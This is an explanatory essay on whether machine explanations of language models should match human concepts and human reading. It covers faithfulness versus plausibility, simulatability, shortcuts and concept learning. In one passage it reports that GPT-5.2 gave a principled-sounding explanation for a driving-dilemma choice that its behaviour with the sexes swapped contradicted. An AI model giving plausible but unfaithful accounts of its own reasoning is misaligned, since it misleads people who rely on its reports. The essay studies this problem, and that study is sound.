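# Whether machine explanations should match human concepts and human reading

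## What a machine explanation is and what it could match

A machine explanation is an account, given to a person, of why an artificial intelligence model produced a particular output. Language models are the programs behind chatbots, translation systems and text classifiers. An explanation of a language model's output may be a few marked words, the name of a concept inside the model, or several sentences of reasons. Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that builds and tests such explanations. It has grown with the use of language models in medicine, finance and law. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that mistakes in these areas can have serious consequences and that someone must be accountable for them.

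A machine explanation describes a computation on numbers to a person who has been reading since childhood and has firm habits in judging what counts as a reason. The computation may not fit those habits, and it is not obvious which of the two the explanation should match.

### From text to output

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the surrounding vectors into each token's vector, so that "cold" gets different vectors in "a cold beer" and "a cold performance". After the last layer, the model converts the vectors into an output. BERT-type models process the whole text at once and often serve as classifiers. GPT-type models predict the next token using only the preceding ones,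 and they write an answer by repeating that step.

The last conversion can be very simple. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built a film-review classifier on a small language model, DistilBERT. The classifier averages the token vectors of a review into one vector of 768 numbers, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products. If the sum is high, it classifies the review as positive. Someone who saw this whole calculation still wouldn't know why the review was classified that way, because none of the 768 numbers has a name.

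### One review, four explanations

In an invented example, somebody asks why a language model labeled this review positive: "Slow to start, but Morgan Freeman is superb, and in the end it is a great movie."

One possible answer marks the words "superb" and "great movie". An attribution method produces such marks by scoring how much each input word contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several families of these methods. Some delete or mask words and record how the output changes. Others, such as LIME, fit a simple model to the large model's behaviour on inputs close to that review. The words a person marks as the reason for a label are a human highlight (the literature says "human rationale"). *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) gives "great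 movie" as the typical rationale for a positive review.

Another answer, such as "the positive-sentiment feature was strongly active", names something inside the model. A concept is a category or property that a person or a model can apply to new cases and use in further tasks. A human concept is one that at least one person uses and can communicate about. A machine concept is a reusable unit of information inside a model, whether or not people have a word for it. Sentiment seems to be both. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in a range of models a single direction in the space of internal vectors mostly captures sentiment, with positive at one extreme and negative at the other. The researchers supplied the name "sentiment" for this direction, which has no label inside the model.

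The model can also write the explanation itself. A self-explanation is its reply when asked why it chose a label, such as "I chose positive because the reviewer praises the lead actor and calls the film great." A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text the model writes before it gives the label, such as "The opening is slow. Two strong compliments follow, and the last is about the whole film. So, positive."

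Let x be the review, y the label, z an explanation written after the label, and r a trace written before it. In Sun's notation, the model draws z from p(z | x, y), with the label already fixed, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce the label. With a trace, the model draws r from p(r | x) and then y from p(y | x, r), so the label can depend on the trace. It doesn't have to, because the model may output "positive" whatever it writes in the trace.

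### Faithful, plausible, good for prediction

All four explanations sound reasonable, but that is little evidence that they are true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. To show the danger of confusing them, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but false.

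Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people for ratings or by comparing the explanation with one that people wrote or marked. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can look up the model's true reasoning to compare with the explanation. For highlighted words, the common test is erasure. Researchers delete the marked words and check whether the model's confidence falls (comprehensiveness), or keep only the marked words and check whether the label stays the same (sufficiency). *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) objects that language models may still predict a sentiment after every sentiment word is deleted, and that text with missing words can cause behaviour that normal text would not. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because any simplification loses information, so they want faithfulness treated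 as a matter of degree.

Simulatability is how well someone given the explanation can predict the model's outputs on other inputs. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed participants a yes/no question and a "robot's" answer, then asked them to predict the robot's answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The instructions told participants to leave their own opinion out of the prediction, so scoring well also required predicting the model's mistakes.

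A raw score can mislead here. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models in place of human predictors and found that on several datasets they matched the classifier more than 70 percent of the time from the task description and class names alone, with no explanation and no example of its behaviour. What counts is the improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express it as a share of the improvement that was possible:

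gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's faithfulness by how much it helps an observer predict what the model does on related inputs. The gain is the percentage by which the explanation reduces the observer's error rate. If an observer is right 80 percent of the time without the explanation and 86 percent with it, the error rate falls from 20 percent to 14 percent, a gain of 30 percent. Across 18 models, explanations that the models gave of their own behavior achieved gains of 11 to 37 percent. An explanation can still be faithful without helping an observer predict the model, or help without being faithful, though the principle behind the measure is attractive.

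An explanation that is only plausible is the easiest kind to produce. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive because it contains the name "Morgan Freeman", while a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, outputs "the reviewer calls it a great movie". Readers will find this convincing and wrongly expect the classifier to label a hostile review of another Freeman film negative. Mayne and colleagues found a real case. In a driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

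An explanation can be faithful to a model without making sense to people. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that removing the sentiment direction from a model's internal vectors eliminated 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of film-review sentences. Removing the direction only at commas caused nearly half of that loss, because the model had been collecting the sentiment of the preceding words at those positions. An explanation that marked the comma after "superb" could therefore be accurate about where the information was. Most readers would find it absurd, and they could not use it to predict anything, since good and bad reviews both have commas.

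Poché and colleagues constructed a case of simulatability alone. They hid the label names behind codes such as Class_0 and Class_1, so that the predictor had to learn from the explanations what the codes stood for. Then they added a dummy explanation that only names the class, which for film reviews amounts to "Class_0 goes with positive". This gives no reason for calling a review positive and contains nothing about how the classifier works, yet it scored higher than every genuine concept explanation in the comparison. Once the predictor knew what the codes meant, it could judge the reviews itself.

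### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the text and the right answer that holds in some data but fails elsewhere, because the feature does not determine the answer. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, give the example of the name Spielberg, which appears in favourable reviews because many Spielberg films are well liked, but would also appear in reviews of a bad Spielberg film. In the simple word-counting classifier they trained on film reviews, "seagal", for the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal, had a larger weight than "failure". Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, attribute such links to confounding, in which something else, such as a common cause, explains why the word and the label occur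 together.

A shortcut is a quick rule that a person or a model applies to surface features. It is often right but fails in identifiable cases. Machine-learning researchers mostly apply the word to models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and suggests that all learning systems, including biological ones, may pick them up.

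Grunenwald and colleagues planted one on purpose. They inserted "Morgan Freeman" into some positive training reviews and "Adam Sandler" into some negative ones, with a minority of mismatches, and trained the classifier in the ordinary way. They then tested it on the same reviews in three versions:

| Test reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No name inserted | 75.9% |
| Name agrees with the true label | 87.0% |
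| Name points to the wrong label | 57.4% |

The correlation in the texts does not prove that a reader uses it as a shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests whether a model does so by editing a suspect feature out of a text, keeping the meaning, and checking whether the prediction changes. On sentiment data, it found no features that the models exploited. The planted names therefore show what a film-review classifier can learn, but not that every such classifier has learned something similar.

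Judging highlighted words is further complicated because a word can be necessary for a label without being sufficient for it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) defines a word's probability of necessity as the chance that the right label would change if a different word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with another label would produce the label in question. A director's name scores low on both. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, because replacing it may change the label but its presence alone doesn't determine the label. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, which makes "not" spurious. They admit that on a strict reading almost every word is spurious, because context can always change its effect. But no competent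 reader ignores "not", and a model that relies on it is taking a shortcut only if it neglects the words that "not" combines with.

### Four things "matching people" can mean

People who want explanations to match human understanding may be asking for any of four things.

A match in vocabulary means that the explanation uses words and concepts its reader knows. A match in evidence means that the explanation points to what people would point to if asked to justify the label. A match in reasoning concerns the model more than the explanation, and means that the model reaches its output in roughly the way a person would. A match in understanding means that the reader comes away with true beliefs about the model. The film review example shows that an explanation can have one kind of match without another.

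| What the classifier relies on, and the explanation | Vocabulary | Evidence | Reasoning | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor's name; "great movie" highlighted | yes | yes | no | no |
| The actor's name; "Morgan Freeman" highlighted | yes | no | no | yes |
| The praise; a printout of 768 numbers | no | no | roughly | no |
| The praise; "superb" and "great movie" highlighted | yes | yes | roughly | yes |

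The top row should worry anyone who scores explanations by how human they look. The second row shows a faithful explanation of a bad classifier. It doesn't match people in evidence, and readers can tell from the mismatch that something is wrong. An explanation can match in both evidence and understanding only when the model already works much as people do, as in the bottom row.

A match in evidence also requires people to agree on the evidence. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that on ambiguous or subjective tasks, such as spotting hate speech, annotators give different labels and reasons depending on their backgrounds and values, so if there is only one reference explanation, a single perspective can be mistaken for the standard.

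### Where the questions come from

Much of the debate grew out of a routine practice in which researchers collect human highlights, treat them as the correct explanations, and score a machine explanation by its overlap with them. Sometimes they ask people to rate the explanation directly. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, asks annotators about plausibility with the question, "Would you select similar words or phrases to justify the given label?" It also asks them to rate faithfulness from 1 to 5. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. On their view, both ratings measure plausibility.

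The other origin is a worry about readers. In *Beware the Rationalization Trap!* (2022), Sevastjanova and El-Assady warned that language is deceptively familiar. People understand text intuitively and effortlessly, and when an explanation of a language model is incomplete, they "fill the missing gaps" from their own understanding. Someone who sees "superb" highlighted assumes that the model knows the word is praise and would treat "magnificent" the same way, though the highlight supports neither belief.

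The first question is whether language models learn human concepts, and whether they need to. If they don't learn them, an explanation in familiar words may be a poor translation. The second is whether people rely on unreliable statistical regularities when they read. If they do, human highlights are a less reliable standard than those who score explanations against them assume. The third is whether explanations should be made to agree with human interpretation at all, since an explanation that matches human vocabulary or evidence can leave the reader with false beliefs about the model.

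## Whether language models learn human concepts, and whether they need to

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, found one argument repeated in much of the machine-learning literature. The argument is that people rely on concepts when they recognise a picture or write a sentence, and neural networks, including language models, now do the same tasks, so they must have developed the same concepts. It often comes with the belief that each concept is represented by a single unit of the network. If the argument held, explaining a model would mostly mean finding its concepts and naming them.

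### Two tests for having a concept

The argument is hard to check without an account of what having a concept involves. Freiesleben describes two roles that concepts play but offers no definition. Concepts help people sort things, so a person who has the concept of a metro can tell fairly reliably which transport systems are metros. They also support tasks, so a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen. Both abilities come in degrees. For example, a child may add positive numbers well but fail with negative ones.

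He uses these roles to derive two tests for whether part of a model represents a concept. The activity test requires the part to become active when the concept is present. The removal test requires that removing or altering the part takes away or changes what the concept contributes to the output. A part that passes only the activity test may be like a warning light, which comes on when the engine overheats but doesn't affect the engine.

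Tests that remove units give only weak support to some well-known evidence that single units represent concepts. In 2017 Bau and colleagues compared the region of a picture where a unit was active with the region where people saw, say, a wheel. They matched the unit to the concept if the overlap was more than 4 percent of the two regions' combined area. Even in their best examples, the overlap was only about 30 percent. When the same group later removed such units, accuracy on the affected class fell by about 8 percent on average, though by 50 percent in one extreme case. Freiesleben concludes that the case for single units is weak.

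His tests still allow for a concept that is spread over many units, because the "part" can be any combination of a model's components. The sentiment direction described earlier is a good candidate, since it tracks whether a text is positive or negative, and a model lost most of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews without it. So at least one human concept does well on both tests in a language model, but the quick argument's conclusion is much broader.

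### One task, many sets of features

A network may do the same task as people without learning the same concepts. Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use what defines the two classes, such as shape; other cues that people use, such as laces; reliable cues that people ignore, such as the fine texture of knitted fabric; or accidents of the data, such as a background that happened to appear behind most of the shoes. A network using any of these would score well on test pictures from the same collection, so a good score doesn't show which it uses.

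Real networks seem to use a mixture of concepts people would recognise and patterns peculiar to their training data. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would fail if the network had learned only patterns peculiar to its first data set. Some of what networks learn is also recognisably human. A method called TCAV, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from pictures that do and don't show a chosen concept, finds the direction in the network's internal vectors that best separates them, and checks whether a shift along that direction changes the output. It showed that one image classifier used the colour red to recognise fire engines and that another associated aprons with women. But researchers have to supply the concept, so they can find only concepts they already have. A direction meant to represent basketballs may also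 represent orange instead, if basketballs are the only orange things in the examples.

The classic evidence that models learn different concepts from people comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. In a well-known one, a classifier labels a picture of a panda a gibbon after noise too faint to see is added. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that such failures need not be defects. They altered pictures so that a classifier mislabeled them, then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. Nearly every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier did well on ordinary pictures. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that really do predict the class. Freiesleben speculates that, for prediction alone, there are probably many more useful concepts that people don't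 use than ones they do.

All of this evidence except the sentiment direction comes from image classifiers, and a language model learns from very different material.

### What text adds

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, list the belief that deep networks "accidentally learn human concepts" among the misconceptions of explainability research. They doubt it for several reasons. Common training techniques such as dropout, which switches units off at random, push a network to spread information across its units. People share concepts partly because they have to communicate, and training does not impose that need on a network. People also face many different tasks, while a network trained for one simple classification task can rely on shortcuts.

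The points about communication and variety are strong against an image classifier and much weaker against a language model. People wrote all of a language model's training text, usually for somebody else to understand, and the text covers most of what people do. In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) argue that a vocabulary is a store of abstractions that earlier generations worked out. Hardly anyone could invent number words, but everyone who learns a language with number words picks them up, and people who lack them struggle with exact quantities even in a numerate culture. On this view, a system that becomes very good at predicting text should acquire the same abstractions, because they shaped the text. Comparing networks trained on language with networks trained on everything else would test this directly. Lupyan and colleagues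 predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and with reasoning about other minds.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, turn a similar idea into a theorem. Let x be the text so far, y the next token, and z₁, …, z_ℓ the concepts behind both, such as tense, topic or sentiment. Assume that the concepts generate the text:

p(x, y) = Σ_z p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z)

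Then, under certain conditions, a model that has learned to predict y has an internal vector f(x) of the form

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(z₁ | x); …; log p(z_ℓ | x)] + b

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. In words, the model's vector is a weighted mixture of how probable the text makes each value of each concept. One condition is that the text nearly settles which concepts are at work.

The theorem explains why a direction for sentiment might turn up in a model that nobody taught about sentiment. But it is close to circular as evidence that models learn human concepts, because the concepts behind text, z, are defined as ones people can interpret. If text also has regularities that nobody has named, the same mathematics would imply that the vector contains those too. Many ways of unmixing the vector fit equally well, so to extract any concepts, Liu and colleagues must also assume that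 only a few are active at a time.

There is some direct evidence that predicting text draws on human categories. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties of words through the training of two small language models. Seven were linguistic categories, such as part of speech or type of named entity, and five were word statistics. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, can show that a property is readable from those vectors, but not that the model uses it. So they also measured how sensitive the model's prediction error was to changes along the directions the probe reads, and subtracted the result for a probe trained on random labels. In the larger model, 90 percent of these differences were positive from the 64th training step on. For 9 of the 12 properties, sensitivity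 first peaked before the property's readability rose fastest.

That is more than the activity test requires but less than the removal test requires. It suggests that a language model learns part of speech because its training error depends on it.

### Comparing categories

Sorting, the first of the two roles, is easy to compare directly. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three psychology studies of the 1970s, in which people had rated how good an example each item was of its category, such as a chair as an example of furniture. They extracted the vectors for these items from more than 40 language models, grouped them with a standard clustering procedure, and compared the groups with the human categories. They scored the match on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. The models' best layers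 averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

Within categories, the agreement between models and people mostly disappears. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector is to the vector for its category, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with the human ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that grouped items best also tended to match the ratings less well than the input layer did.

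They also argue that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. Their score adds the information needed to describe a grouping to the spread of the vectors within each group, and every model's clusters scored better than the human categories. This argument is less convincing, because the clustering procedure minimises that same spread, which gave its groups an advantage from the start. The typicality result is also limited, because distances between vectors are only one way a model could hold the information. A model might rank robins as more typical birds than penguins when asked, even if the distances between its vectors don't reflect that ranking.

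Other work finds closer agreement. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) examined the representations that language models form while inferring a concept from a prompt. These representations converged on a structure that stayed stable across contexts, predicted people's judgments and matched patterns of brain activity. The two results are compatible if models have human-like structure that appears when they infer a concept but is harder to see in the vectors of single words.

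### Learning a rule from examples

Testing the second role, supporting tasks, requires a task on which people and models can be compared step by step. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) used an experiment in which people learned what makes an object "wudsy". Participants saw sets of one to five shapes of various sizes and colours, guessed which were wudsy, and then learned the right answers. There were 112 rules, from "blue" to "same shape as a yellow object", each with about 75 objects and 22 participants. The models got the same objects as text, such as "medium blue rectangle".

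Late in each list, people were right 83.5 percent of the time, and Gemma-7B, a small open model, was right 84.0 percent of the time. People and the model could score equally while using different methods, so Loo and colleagues also compared how they learned, object by object. They adjusted about 2 percent of Gemma's parameters so that it imitated human responses, then tested it on lists it hadn't seen. Its probability of answering "wudsy" explained 84.8 percent of the variation in how many people gave that answer, a better fit than the best earlier model of the task, which had logical operators built in. The tuned model made many of the same mistakes as people at the same points.

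Loo and colleagues think it more likely that tuning gave more weight to concepts the model already had than that it taught new ones. Without tuning, the fit was much looser, and an earlier study by Ellis put GPT-4 at about 42 percent. But the fit on 20 rules left out of the tuning was as good as if they had been included. On a rule about the majority colour, an idea that none of the 112 rules used, tuning made almost no difference. The model also failed on some rules that people learn, such as "same color as another object", where it stayed near chance.

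*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) fitted a range of image models to people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. Before fitting, the models' internal arrangements of the objects correlated with each other at only about 0.2 to 0.5, but afterwards they were much more alike. A good fit therefore shows what a model can be made to match, and may hide how the model worked before fitting.

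### Form and meaning

According to one well-known argument, none of this could amount to having human concepts, however good the match. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on form, that is, text with no link to anything outside it, cannot learn meaning, which they take to be the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and eventually impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other person is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give useful help because it has never encountered sticks or bears.

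Lupyan and colleagues' argument is a reply to this one, though they don't name it. Text comes from people who do know sticks and bears, and enough of it contains the structure of their world, including much about how things look and what causes what. A language model has read text by millions of people, many of whom wrote about weapons, while the octopus overheard only two people.

The two sides partly disagree about what should count as having a concept. Freiesleben's roles require a system to sort cases and do tasks, and a model can do both with text alone. Bender and Koller require a link to the world and to a speaker's intentions, which correct sorting alone would not supply. The roles matter more for explanations, because a reader who learns that a model "detected a bear" will use that to predict what the model does with other text about bears, and the prediction can succeed whether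 or not the model's concept is based on experience.

The argument predicts that models trained on text alone will be weakest on concepts that depend on the senses, and they are. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. Both models agreed strongly with people on dimensions such as emotion but agreed less on sensory and motor ones. GPT-4, which had also learned from images, did better than GPT-3.5.

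*Grounded Concreteness* (Roy, Wang and MacLellan, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between two text-only Llama models and the versions of them that Meta had trained further on images. All four models answered the same written questions, without pictures. The vision versions were more accurate, scoring 77.5 percent against 68.0 in the smaller pair and 85.5 against 78.8 in the larger, and their advantage was largest on the questions with the most concrete words. They also had more parameters and more training, so the whole gain can't be attributed to images. But those differences don't obviously explain why concrete questions gained most, so the results favour a weaker form of Bender and Koller's worry, that a model trained only on text learns some concepts less fully.

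*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of a concept, using 21 language models, and found a large and consistent difference between models and people in what they tied abstract concepts to. However, two of the models had internal features related to the senses, inner states and social life, so part of the gap may lie in what models produce when asked rather than in what they represent internally.

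### Do models converge on the same concepts?

If there were one best way to represent the world, models and people might both be approaching it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that models' internal representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even when one model is trained on images and another on text, because they approach a common statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the idea to people by treating brain activity as another projection of that reality.

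Two models' vectors usually differ in length and have no common axes, so researchers compare relations among items instead. Take n pictures with their captions. For each pair i, find the k nearest neighbours of the picture in the image model, N_X(i), and of the caption in the language model, N_Y(i). The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

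With 1,024 pairs and 10 neighbours, two unrelated models would score about 1 percent.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the reported convergence came from how it was measured. Several popular measures compare the arrangement of all items at once, and the score expected by chance rises with the number of entries in each vector, which tends to be greater in larger models. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption belonged to which picture, recomputed the best match each time, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Over 204 pairs of models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45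 on one standard overall measure, but stayed near 0.85 on neighbour overlap. As language models improve, their representations seem to become more like those of vision models in which items are close together, but not in how close they are.

Two replies followed within months. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that the comparison had changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is both local and independent of exact distances. They joined all the items in each model into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This measure covers the whole arrangement but still doesn't depend on exact distances. After the same correction, it too rose with ability. Agreement on exact distances was weaker, both among nearby items and among distant ones. In *From Plato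 to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that correcting for the best match among layers can itself remove a trend, so overall convergence remains an open question.

There is some convergence, then, but it seems to be more in which things are related than in their exact positions. Shani and colleagues similarly found decent agreement on categories but little on how typical each member is of its category.

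But models can converge with each other without converging with people. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. People wrote the captions and chose what to photograph, so at least part of the agreement could arise because the models have all learned human habits of description. That would give more reason to expect human concepts in the models, but their agreement would be weak evidence about reality.

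### Do models need human concepts to be accurate?

In principle, language models don't need to learn human concepts. Freiesleben points out that the best possible predictor depends only on the probability of each answer given the input, so a model can use any internal process that produces the right probabilities. For example, Loo and colleagues tuned one version of Gemma to imitate people and another on the correct answers. The second version was more accurate on this task, at 92.7 percent, but it matched human responses less closely than the imitator did, explaining only 57.6 percent of their variation.

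BERT-large did well against much larger models, which also suggests that closeness to human categories doesn't simply grow with ability. Shani and colleagues report no link between their compression score and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But their two correlation coefficients were −0.20 and 0.51, which differ even in sign, so they are weak evidence on whether a link exists.

Accuracy does require something human in one sense, because the right answers to many language tasks are human categories, such as whether a review is positive or whether a message is a threat. A model that labels them correctly has to group the cases roughly as people do, but it can use a different method, as in the example of the sweater's texture.

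### Do they need them to generalise to new data?

A more promising reason to want human concepts is that a model without them may rely on cues that fail in new cases. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. A model that used the animal's features would avoid this error.

Yet snow is a human concept too, as are Morgan Freeman, whose name misled the film-review classifier described earlier, and gender, which the apron classifier used. These classifiers went wrong by using familiar concepts for questions those concepts don't settle. Freiesleben makes a related point about adversarial examples, arguing that models often fail to learn which features should overrule others and which ones are causes. For example, people with more pets may repay their loans more often, even though getting a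 pet doesn't make someone more creditworthy.

Most experiments on whether human-like representations make models more robust are in vision. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) cites earlier studies that link human-like representations to learning from fewer examples, better results on unfamiliar data and resistance to adversarial changes. These links don't show which causes which. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) describes an experiment that comes closer to showing causation. Researchers trained image models to match recordings from a monkey brain region that handles object recognition, and the models became harder to fool and behaved more like people.

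An image classifier can resist adversarial changes without categorising images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 of the most robust classifiers available on 1,008 stimuli that people had also judged. The classifiers agreed with people 60.7 to 73.2 percent of the time, against a ceiling of about 86 to 88 percent set by how consistent people were with one another. The more robust classifiers were no closer to people than the rest. Making a model more human-like may be one way to make it robust, but it isn't the only way.

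Researchers can train a model to judge similarity more as people do. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine image models with versions that had received extra training based on human similarity judgments. The models predicted 48.0 percent of people's choices among three objects before the extra training and 57.9 percent after it. This gain in agreement does not show whether the models also handled new data better.

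Applying any of this to language would be risky. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after faint noise is added, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so "robust" doesn't mean quite the same thing for text. The nearest equivalent for text is to train a model to rely on the words that people highlight.

### Do they need them to be explainable?

The case for human concepts looks strongest here, since an explanation has to use words its reader knows. Freiesleben grants that people understand the features they rely on, and that it may be worth forcing a model to use those features where safety is at stake. One design, the concept bottleneck model, first predicts a list of named concepts and then predicts the answer from them. It needs training data labelled with every concept, and such data rarely exist.

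The danger is in assuming that a model has the concept when it doesn't. Freiesleben and König distinguish an explanation, which gives the actual reasons for a decision, from a justification, which gives good reasons for it. They complain that researchers shape explanation methods until the results look intuitive, which fits the methods to human expectations instead of to the model. Giving an unfamiliar machine concept a familiar name also fits an explanation to human expectations, on a smaller scale. If an explanation lists a model's "bird" feature as active, the reader will expect robins to activate it more than penguins. The weak correlations that Shani and colleagues found give some reason to think that the reader could be wrong.

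But an explanation can be useful even if the model doesn't think like a person. Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule for "wudsy" before labelling each new set of objects. For the simpler rules, which need only "and", "or" and "not", its labels followed the stated rule 96.3 percent of the time, although its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1 percent of cases. For the harder rules, it never arrived at the true rule, but its labels still followed the stated one 95.5 percent of the time in the sample the researchers checked. Where the true rule was "one of the smallest", GPT-4 ended with "large or (medium triangle) or (small (rectangle or triangle))". That rule is convoluted and wrong, but a reader who understands its terms could use it to predict GPT-4's next answer.

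Every word in that rule is a human concept, so a reader can understand it even though few people would come up with the combination. Having to state a rule lowered GPT-4's accuracy late in the lists from 98.7 to 93.4 percent on the simpler rules and from 73.7 to 68.7 percent on the harder ones. The labels may also have agreed with the rule partly because the rule was already in GPT-4's context when it chose them.

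If even the parts are unfamiliar, the reader might still learn them, and they would then be human concepts too. Freiesleben notes that human concepts keep changing. A hundred years ago, for example, nobody had the concept of a smartphone.

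## Concepts that models have and people lack

If human concepts keep changing, people might acquire some new ones from models. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) represents the concepts and knowledge of people and of a machine as two overlapping sets, H and M. M ∩ H contains what both have, H − M what only people have, and M − H what only the machine has. The paper's example of M − H is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win.

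When a model has a concept that people lack (one in M − H), an explanation in words its reader already knows must either leave the concept out or give it the misleading name of the nearest human one. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suspect that human names mislead even for concepts that models and people seem to share. They expect a model's concept of sentiment to differ systematically from the human one, and would write it sentiment_M as a reminder.

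Chess programs provide good evidence that models and people share some concepts, and some hints of concepts that only models have. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, yet McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could read many human chess concepts from its internal vectors. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They recovered human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy from its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent from deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations", which goes a little beyond the evidence. A low score shows that a human concept is hard to read at that layer, which could also happen if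 the network had finished using it.

### Alien concepts

Many of the concepts that models have and people lack may be unfamiliar but still translatable into human terms. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) reserve the term "alien concept" for a machine concept that matters to the model's computation and that nobody can effectively translate into human terms. They conjecture that neural networks with general intelligence have few or no such concepts.

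Ayonrinde and Jaburi restate the conjecture as a principle called Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, and in its weak form, most of it. Both forms allow people as much time as they need, as well as concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. The principle is based on an analogy with the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can likewise understand any other mind of the same "explanatory complexity class". Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not define that class or argue that the principle is true. They point out that research into models' internal mechanisms needs at least the weak form to be true, because nobody could explain a model whose main concepts people cannot grasp.

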